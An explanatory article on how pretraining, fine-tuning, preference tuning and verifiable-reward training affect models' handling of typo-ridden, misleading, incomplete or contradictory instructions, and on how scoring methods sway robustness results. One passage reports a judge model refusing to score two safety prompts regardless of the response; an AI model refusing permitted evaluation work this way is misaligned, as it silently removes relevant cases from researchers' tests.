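# How training objectives affect language models' robustness to corrupted and constraint-violating instructions

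## What can go wrong with an instruction, and what does each stage of training reward?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Chatbots and AI agents run on these models, and people direct them with instructions, which are requests in ordinary written language. Developers train a model to follow instructions in stages. They first train it on text from the web, books and code, which produces a *base model* that only predicts what comes next. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then makes example responses to instructions more likely, and *preference tuning* makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. Increasingly, developers add *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each of the model's responses and the result determines the reward. A model that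 has completed all of its developer's training stages is an *instruct model*.

People often give models faulty instructions. They misspell words, forget attachments or ask for two incompatible things. A model's *robustness* is how little its performance or behaviour worsens when an instruction has faults like these, and it depends in part on what each stage of training rewarded.

### One request and six faults

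Suppose someone sends a model this request: "Summarise the attached report in three bullet points." It can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Fault | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Typos and missing words | "Sumarise teh atached report thre bulet" |
| Misleading task description | "Correct the spelling in the attached report in three bullet points", from a web form with the wrong label; the user wants a summary |
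| Missing information | The original request, with no report attached |
| Requirements that exclude each other | "Summarise the attached report in exactly three bullet points, with a separate bullet for each of its five chapters" |
| Unusual constraint | "Summarise the attached report in three bullet points without using a comma" |
| Clash with a standing rule | The original request, sent to a service whose developer has told the model never to write lists |

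A *corrupted instruction* has damaged wording or content, such as typos, a misleading description or missing information, so the model receives something other than what the user wants. A *constraint-violating instruction* is one that the model cannot carry out without breaking a constraint in force. The constraint may be in the same request, as when a user asks for a bullet on each of five chapters but allows only three bullets, or in a standing rule, as when a user asks for a list and the rule bans lists. A ban on commas belongs to neither group. It is clear and a careful writer could follow it, but it runs against the habits of a model trained on text full of commas.

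Misspelling a word changes the *tokens* a model receives, which are the whole words or fragments of words that it processes. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and explains that an unfamiliar string is split into smaller pieces that the vocabulary does contain. The model therefore still receives "sumarise", but in fragments. Barolo credits this with some robustness to textual variation, though the model must also have learned that those fragments mean the same as the usual word.

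A model can repair the instruction and proceed, follow it literally, point out the problem (with or without attempting the task), or decline. It can also fall back on the most common response to that kind of request, which for the comma ban would be an ordinary summary with commas.

None of these responses is always right. Repair suits the typos, where a question about spelling would waste the user's time. For the comma ban, repair is the worst choice, since treating the ban as a slip defeats the request. If no report is attached, the model has nothing to repair from and would have to invent a report to proceed. The best response to the five-chapter request is debatable, because a sentence naming the conflict does little harm in a chat but may break a program that expects only three bullets. Declining is excessive when the standing rule only sets a format, but correct when the rule forbids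 summaries of confidential reports. The choice is hard because a mistake and an odd wish can look the same on the page, and only context separates them. "Correct the spelling in three bullet points" is strange because a form carries the wrong label, whereas a user who writes "without using a comma" actually wants something strange.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the October 2026 revision, which OpenAI presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. They are therefore strong evidence about the goal, but not the goal itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should grasp what people actually want and not just follow their words.

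The revised text also warns against the opposite error. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI faults both a model that follows instructions "only literally" and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can, check when the user might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The five-chapter request is arguably such a case. Constantin notes that OpenAI also concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A developer can describe the behaviour it wants in prose, but training works through numerical objectives, which provide much less guidance on faulty instructions.

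### Predicting text and imitating responses

For a training document made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the pretraining objective is to minimise the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $w_{<t}$ for all tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ for the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

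The formula has no symbol for an instruction, so a request is just the opening of a document. After a misspelt request, the most likely continuation might be an answer, more misspelt text, or a forum reply complaining about the spelling. Even when the instruction is sound, base models frequently repeat themselves or extend the input instead of answering it, as Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) observe in *RLSR*.

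SFT keeps the logarithm and changes what the sum covers. With $x$ for the instruction and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ for the tokens of an example response, Wang and colleagues write the loss as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ means the response tokens before position $i$. The instruction now appears only as a condition. During pretraining a typo is itself something to predict, whereas under this loss the model learns to predict what a good response looks like given the typo.

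What counts as a good response to a faulty instruction $x$ depends entirely on the person or model that wrote the training example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI asked labellers to infer the intent behind each prompt as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Examples written this way teach a model to repair faulty instructions, but few teach it to point out that a request makes no sense.

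Automatic filtering can have a similar effect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT dataset built by generating responses to prompts with checkable constraints, checking each constraint with a program, and keeping only the correct responses. No response can satisfy two contradictory constraints, so the filter should remove any example that contains them. The dataset made up about 359,000 of the 2.27 million examples for the smaller reasoning model, which therefore got a lot of practice at satisfying constraints but presumably very little at noticing impossible ones.

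The SFT loss also weights every token in the example equally, so a position where a comma would violate a ban on commas counts no more than a choice between "big" and "large".

### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the single example with a judgement. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the set. They then trained a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a numerical score, by minimising

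$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. The labeller preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form (6 for four responses, 36 for nine), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a labeller would prefer $y_w$.

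The language model then generates responses of its own, and training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over responses sampled from the current model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and is zero when the two match. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. InstructGPT's reference was its own SFT model. Its main version also added a term that rewarded continued prediction of pretraining text, because performance on some standard tests had dropped without it.

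The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. If an instruction asks for a summary of a report that nobody attached, and every response invents one, one still ranks highest, and the reward model learns which invented summary reads best. Labellers could also misread the request, because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out about their own labellers, they were not the users who wrote the prompts.

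The second formula has a known solution, which makes the role of the reference model plain:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best attainable model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. If the reward is the same for every response to $x$, the exponential cancels with $Z(x)$ and $\pi^*$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So when the reward does not distinguish between responses to a certain kind of faulty instruction, the objective favours whatever the SFT model already did.

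*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised, uses the same solution to dispense with the separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is identical for two responses to the same prompt, so it disappears from their difference. Putting that difference into the pairwise loss, with the trained model in place of $\pi^*$, leaves

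$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $g_\theta(y)$ compares the trained model's probability for a response with the reference model's. The loss depends only on how much the preferred response gains relative to the rejected one, and it falls as that gain grows. A response that appears in no pair, such as a question about the missing report, has no term in the loss and can become more or less likely as a side effect. If both responses in a pair repair a misspelt request, the model learns something about style or accuracy from the pair but not whether to repair the request.

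### Rewards from a checking program

RLVR needs no new formula. Wang and colleagues note that it shares the reward-and-KL objective with RLHF and differs only in where the reward comes from. Replacing the learned score with a check $v(x,y)$, which in the simplest case equals 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

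This method suits a comma ban well because a program can count commas. When an instruction is corrupted, the reward depends on what the check tests. A check written for the original request rewards a model that works out the meaning despite the typos, while a check written for a misleading description rewards literal obedience. A sensible question about a missing attachment scores 0, the same as nonsense, unless the check accepts it.

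Training can also fail to teach a model how to handle contradictory requirements. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If it samples eight responses to the request for exactly three bullets and five separate chapters, and the check demands both, all eight score 0 and none is better than the average. Ettinger and colleagues remove such uniform groups from their training batches because they provide no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. The model is therefore not penalized for ignoring the contradiction or rewarded for mentioning it.

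### The order of the stages

InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. They trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version's outputs to GPT-3's. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did. It still sometimes answered as if a false premise in the instruction were true, which is roughly what one would expect, since the labellers tried to make sense of each prompt.

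Commercial developers now disclose little about their training data. The OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI is the best place to inspect a current pipeline, because the institute publishes its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model). *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official recipe for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 starts with pretraining, followed by a shorter "mid-training" stage, SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. The first RLVR round uses mathematics and instruction-following prompts, and the second uses only mathematics.

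Its successor, Olmo 3, has two main variants. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) traces both from a shared base through SFT on worked-out reasoning. The Instruct variant then receives SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO and RLVR, while the Think variant goes straight to its own DPO and RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues also released RL-Zero models, trained with RLVR directly from the base model. These are useful because a base model and an instruct model ordinarily differ in several training objectives at once. Consecutive checkpoints differ by only one stage, although the data changes along with the objective.

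Strictly, a base model has had no training on instructions, and the OLMo base models do not quite fit that definition. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, in the pool that supplied its mid-training data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for the later stages. The mid-training loss is still next-token prediction, but these base models have already been trained on many instructions followed by answers. A small gap between such a model and its tuned version may therefore understate what instruction data contributes.

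Later training stages also build on earlier ones without erasing them. Banaei and colleagues inserted selected documents into OLMo 2's mid-training data and measured how much a single exposure raised the documents' probability, compared with matched documents they had held out. After the full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained. The experiment measured how well the model retained documents, not how it handled instructions, but it gives reason to expect that habits from pretraining can survive post-training too.

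### Faulty instructions and noisy labels

"Noise" can refer to faults in the instructions a finished model receives or to errors in its training data, and robustness to one is not evidence of robustness to the other. In the notation above, a faulty instruction is a damaged $x$ at the time of use. A noisy label is a training comparison with $y_w$ and $y_l$ swapped, or a poor response in the SFT data.

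Some label noise is unavoidable where people disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, each labeller would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. The reward model's loss would then be lowest at a score difference of $\ln(0.84/0.16) \approx 1.66$, whereas with unanimous labellers it would keep falling as the difference grew. This disagreement weakens the training signal for clear prompts as well as garbled ones.

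A misspelt prompt in the training set doesn't make the label wrong. If the response is good, the example teaches the model to recover from the error. But a single example can have both a flawed prompt and a bad label. For Olmo 3 Think's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters. If a prompt referred to a missing report, and the larger model invented its contents while the smaller one asked for the attachment, DPO would train the new model to prefer the invention.

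## How are responses to faulty instructions scored and ranked?

A typical robustness test gives a model a clean instruction and a damaged version of it, scores both responses, and uses the drop in score to measure the effect of the damage. That drop depends on the scoring method as well as the model, because methods differ in how they score a response that repairs the instruction, follows it literally or questions it. In several recent studies, changing the scoring method changed the conclusion.

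### Reference answers and checking programs

The simplest method compares each response with a stored correct answer and reports accuracy, the share that match. Researchers who add typos to a question normally keep the original answer, so a model gets credit for repairing the question but none for asking what it means. When the task description is misleading, the score depends on which answer researchers store. Literal obedience scores zero against the answer to the original task, and repair scores zero against the answer to the misleading description, so opposite behaviours could count as robust on different benchmarks.

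How a program finds the answer in a response can also affect the result. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter instruct model, whether products were relevant to shopping queries. Choi worded the instruction in ten ways and measured *instruction sensitivity*, the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings, before and after further SFT on one wording. In the free-generation test, the model wrote up to six tokens and a program checked whether the output began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In the forced-choice test, a program computed the model's probability for each label and picked the more probable label.

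| Instruction sensitivity | Before SFT | After SFT on wording 1 | After SFT on wording 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

SFT appears to have made the model more sensitive to wording when responses are scored by free generation, but not when they are scored by forced choice. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, since 99.8% of the free responses began with a valid label. Average accuracy was also nearly identical under the two methods, at about 66% before SFT and 67% after. However, free generation commits to the most probable first token, while forced choice multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each label.

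Much of the discrepancy could still be noise. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this test. The accuracies before SFT are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test of 600 items, where a change of 0.005 amounts to three answers. It is safest to treat a small change in sensitivity under a single method as weak evidence about SFT in either direction.

Many instructions have no single correct answer but contain constraints that a program can check. The IFEval benchmark (Zhou et al., 2023) uses constraints such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports the four standard IFEval scores for a Portuguese version of the benchmark. Prompt-level scores give the share of prompts whose response meets every constraint, and instruction-level scores give the share of individual constraints met. Each has a strict form, which checks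 the response as written, and a loose form, which also accepts a response that passes after small edits such as removing an introductory line.

A checking program checks only whether a response obeys the constraint. A good summary without commas passes a comma check, and so does "Which report?" Every response to the earlier request for exactly three bullets, with a separate bullet for each of five chapters, fails at prompt level. At instruction level, a response with either three or five bullets earns half the credit, whether or not the model mentions the conflict. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Token Away from Collapse* that benchmarks of this kind measure whether a response satisfies a constraint, not how good it is. The instruct models they tested obeyed most bans on words and punctuation over 90% of the time, but left out much of the content they would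 otherwise have included.

### Ranking fixed responses by probability

In *likelihood ranking*, a researcher supplies the candidate responses and a program computes the probability the model assigns to each one, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A response's total log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. No token's log-probability is above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Researchers often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, $N$, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report but forgets to attach it. Response A invents a summary, and response B asks for the report.

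| | Tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invents a summary) | 50 | −40 | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| B (asks for the report) | 20 | −30 | −1.5 | 0.22 |

B ranks first by total log-probability, and the model is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely to produce B's exact text than A's. A ranks first when the scores are averaged per token, so one researcher could use these numbers to report that the model favours asking, and another that it favours inventing.

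A response's total log-probability has a clearer meaning than its per-token average, because models generate text from the unnormalised probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised ones. In their tests on one set of human preferences, four preference-tuned models ranked the preferred response first 40–42% of the time by total log-probability, which is below chance, and 53–54% of the time by the per-token average, which is slightly above it.

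Even the total can mislead when a model could say the same thing in many ways. A model that nearly always asks for a missing report might still give a low probability to each exact wording, such as "Could you attach the report?" or "I don't see a file." Likelihood ranking can reward questioning only if the researcher has included a question among the candidates, and then only in that wording. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, also warns against treating likelihood as preference, since style, formatting and frequency all affect it.

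Results also depend on whether the scored text includes the instruction. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open models on ten multiple-choice datasets. They rewrote each answer option as a statement, scored the statements without the question, and picked the one whose tokens the model predicted best on average. Instruction tuning barely changed accuracy on this test, but it sharply raised accuracy when the models answered the questions normally. In a control with 51 models, scoring the options together with the question gave results similar to those from normal answering.

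Li scored responses with the prompt included and found that instruction tuning had a moderate effect. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the preferred response a higher per-token score in 72.6% of 5,120 pairs, and the instruct version did so in 77.1%. The 0.5-billion-parameter models did so in 61.5% (base) and 62.5% (instruct) of pairs, with overlapping confidence intervals. Agreement with the preferences was also lower on pairs about safety and refusals, where plain compliance is often the wrong response. Scoring statements without an instruction therefore seems to miss much of what tuning changes, and it can't measure how a model handles a faulty instruction.

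### When the model would have written something else

Forced-choice scoring always selects one of the given options, even if the model would almost never have written any of them. The software usually discards the probability of all other responses and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to one. If a model's most likely response to a broken question is to point out the problem, the score doesn't reflect that response.

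*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documented this failure with prompts that contained two instructions. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended by asking for A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter. The five permitted numbers typically shared about one quadrillionth of the probability, which the scoring software rescaled into a forecast.

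Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts distinguished readers' correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Their average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.49. When Guo and colleagues then began the model's response with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the next token, the AUC rose to 0.62. This was still poor, and the forecasts' mean squared error remained slightly worse than that of always guessing 50%.

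Other models failed because of prompt formatting or tokenization. The prompts for Mistral and Falcon lacked a final space, so whitespace often appeared in the scored position. For Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish them. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the total probability of the options, looking at what the model would write without restrictions, and checking the end of the prompt and the first token of each option. A low total suggests a failure but does not prove one. In a separate test of true-or-false confidence, the two options also had almost no probability, yet their rescaled scores ranked correct answers well, with an AUC of 0.86 on trivia questions.

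### Scoring one response or comparing two

Open-ended responses need a judge, which is usually another language model with written criteria. The judge can score one response at a time, often from 1 to 10, or compare two responses side by side, which is called *pairwise judging*. The researcher must also decide whether to give the judge the clean instruction or the damaged one. A judge that receives the clean instruction will reward successful repair, but will probably score a sensible clarifying question as a failure to answer. A judge that receives the damaged instruction has to detect the fault itself, and may overlook the same fault as the tested model, such as a missing attachment.

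Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, show what judges can overlook when they score responses separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to answer questions about European financial regulation. Three judge models compared each answer with the regulator's official one and scored it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and citation quality. A program also extracted the legal provisions that each answer cited and computed

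$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of cited provisions that appear in the official answer and $R$ is the share of the official answer's provisions that the model cited.

| | Average judge score | Questions won against the untuned model | Citations per answer | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.96 | – | – | 0.245 |
| SFT | 2.28 | 68% | 5.1 | 0.181 |
| DPO | 2.09 | 49% | 1.6 | 0.229 |

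The SFT model won most of the judged comparisons but had the lowest citation F1. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges took a dense list of citations as evidence of careful sourcing, although most of the extra citations were unsupported. Two of the three judges also barely agreed beyond chance on citation quality, with an agreement of 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 penalises citing a relevant provision that the official answer omits, but that seems unlikely to explain why F1 fell while citations tripled. The wins in the table came from comparing scores given to each response separately, so the study does not show that judges would make the same mistake when comparing responses side by side.

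Pairwise judging can reveal losses in quality that separate scoring misses. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without bans on particular words or punctuation. The bans lowered quality by an average of 3.5% when the judge scored each response separately, and by 23.4% when it compared responses in pairs. For a ban on bullet points, separate scoring showed no drop, while pairwise judging showed a drop of 12.9%. They suggest that a shortened response still reads well, and a judge that sees it alone has no fuller response to compare it with.

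The separate score averages four criteria, whereas the pairwise figure covers only comprehensiveness, which one would expect to suffer most when responses get shorter. Seeing two responses together could also exaggerate the difference between them. However, in another count, across three models, only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained responses survived the bans. The 3.5% figure therefore looks like a serious underestimate, even if some of the gap comes from the choice of criteria.

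Pairwise judging also has weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features that appeal to a judge reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of separate scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models picked winners between responses whose separate scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and they often picked a different winner when they repeated the comparison.

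Pairwise judgments also depend on the order of the responses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found an 8.6-point advantage for the response in the first position, larger than the typical difference between systems that the comparison was meant to detect. When both orders were averaged, pairwise judging was much more reliable than scoring with a generic rubric. Averaging does not remove a preference for longer responses, which *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes as stronger in pairwise comparisons for both human and model judges. This preference is a particular problem for faulty instructions. If an instruction refers to a missing report, the right response may be one line long and the competing response a full page of invented content.

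Model judges sometimes refuse to give a score. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety prompts in a benchmark, whatever the response. Their software had been averaging the scores for the other four without reporting that two were missing. Such refusals can remove the most relevant cases from a test of harmful or rule-breaking instructions.

### Human raters

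People can recognise an odd request that a model judge would miss. The person who wrote the instruction knows what it was supposed to mean, but hired raters, like InstructGPT's labellers, have to guess. If they guess wrong, they reward a response that repairs the instruction incorrectly.

Users also value things other than accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how an average user chooses between two responses from the same model with the same stylistic features. When one has a perfect accuracy score and the other scores 7 out of 10, the user picks the perfect one only 57% of the time, excluding cases where the user rejects both. Accuracy still had the largest effect on choice, mostly because users avoided very inaccurate responses. But users who don't check a response might still choose a fluent summary of a report that the model never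 received.

Scores are more informative when raters answer more specific questions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked ten raters with scientific or technical training to score pairs of responses on six criteria, without telling them which response came from the constrained prompt. Scores for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for readability and verbosity. A single question about overall preference could not have shown this difference. Researchers studying faulty instructions could similarly ask raters whether the response identified the problem, whether it guessed the intended meaning correctly, and whether it invented anything.

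### From comparisons to rankings

A *win rate* is the share of pairwise comparisons that a response or model wins, but researchers differ in how they count undecided cases. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors compared a baseline model with a version tuned with SFT and DPO. The tuned version won 45.8% of the judgements and the baseline won 12.7%. Another 22.8% were ties, and in 18.8% the assessors failed both responses. The reported win rate is 45.8%, but counting each undecided case as half a win would give 66.6%, and dropping those cases would give 78.3%.

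The option to fail both responses is especially useful for faulty instructions. Without it, when both responses invent a summary, the better-written one can count as a win, as it can in the rankings that train a reward model.

To rank many models, researchers often fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each one a strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

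The same formula underlies the reward model and DPO losses. A program chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If model A beats B 75% of the time, their strengths differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the difference between A and C is about 2.20, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

That prediction can fail, because a single strength per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Mixing several kinds of fault could plausibly create such cycles, with one model best at repairing typos and another best at noticing missing files. Even without cycles, the mix of faults affects the ranking. A model that always repairs the instruction will do well on a benchmark made mostly of typos and badly on one made mostly of missing files, so results for each kind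 of fault are more informative than an overall rank.

### Why perfect rankings can leave the writing unchanged

DPO training software usually reports *reward accuracy*, the share of training pairs in which the preferred response has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Menezes and colleagues found that reward accuracy can be nearly perfect even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. They tried to train their 1.7-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests by pairing good refusals with harmful responses the model had written. In the longer of two training rounds, reward accuracy reached about 100% and the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was 1.03, but the model then refused none of 16 harmful requests held out from training.

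The DPO formula shows how this can happen. The reward for a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The reported average reward of +0.85 for refusals means that their log-probability rose by 8.5, which is about a 4,900-fold increase in probability. The gap of 1.03 puts the harmful responses at −0.18, so their probability fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. Suppose a refusal started with a log-probability of −30 and the harmful response with −12. Training would move them to −21.5 and −13.8. The pair would count as correct because the refusal gained more, but the harmful response would still be about 2,200 times more probable.

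Menezes and colleagues also emphasise that training measures the probability of each token given all the earlier tokens of the stored response, whereas a model writing freely has to begin the refusal itself. Training might make "help with that" much more likely after "I can't" without making the model any more likely to open with "I can't".

*Ranking accuracy* is a stricter measure, because it asks whether the preferred response is now more probable than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. They also found that DPO rarely reversed a pair which the reference model had ranked wrongly. This is not what the objective calls for. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, perfect optimisation would give

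$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 84% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 16 million, which would reverse all but the most lopsided rankings, but actual training stops long before the factor gets that large.

More recent results also show that a model can rank responses well without being able to write correct ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of routes through a network, where only the preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's DPO-style rewards ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but it could not write a single correct route. The researchers also proved that a model can separate correct from incorrect responses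 by a reward margin of $\delta$ even if the total probability of the correct ones grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a one-in-a-trillion chance to only about one in 45 million.

A model that ranks its training pairs well may still rank other responses poorly. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained Llama model identified the preferred response 55% of the time, compared with 70% for a dedicated reward model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the margin between correct and rejected responses can grow even as correct responses become less probable, if the probability of the rejected ones falls further. If a developer trains a model to prefer "Please attach the report"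 over an invented summary, the only convincing test is to leave out the report and see what the model writes.

### Comparing base models with instruct models

Base and instruct models need different prompts, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in scores to training. An instruct model takes its prompt in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the response begins. A base model may not respond to a bare request, so researchers usually show it a few solved examples first. *ListQA* (2026) does this because a base model that could produce the right answer might still fail without examples of the format.

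Examples only partly solve the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but the model wrote its reasoning in the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time. If every example shows a request followed by a direct answer, the base model is also less likely to respond to a faulty request with a question.

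Giving both models the same prompt creates a different bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used sentence completions for both base and instruct models, then retested 21 of the instruct models with their own templates because the shared format might have disadvantaged them. The wrong template can make responses much worse. When Menezes and colleagues gave an early version of their model chat templates it had never seen, the average probability of the tokens it wrote fell from 0.66 to 0.35 and its responses wandered off topic. They used only four questions, but researchers running a robustness test with the wrong template could easily mistake such effects for a reaction to damaged wording.

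*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses a better design: it tests both the base and instruct models in plain text and in the chat template. If the instruct model does better in both formats, format alone is an unlikely explanation. Robustness studies need to test all four combinations of model and format with clean and damaged instructions, then measure each model's drop relative to its own clean score in the same format.

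Even then, which model looks more robust can depend on how they express the drop. For example, on a multiple-choice test with four options, typos might lower a base model's score from 30% to 27% and an instruct model's from 80% to 70%. The base model lost fewer points (3 versus 10), but guessing would score 25%, so it lost 60% of its advantage over guessing, while the instruct model lost only about 18%.

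## Do tuned models cope with damaged wording better than base models?

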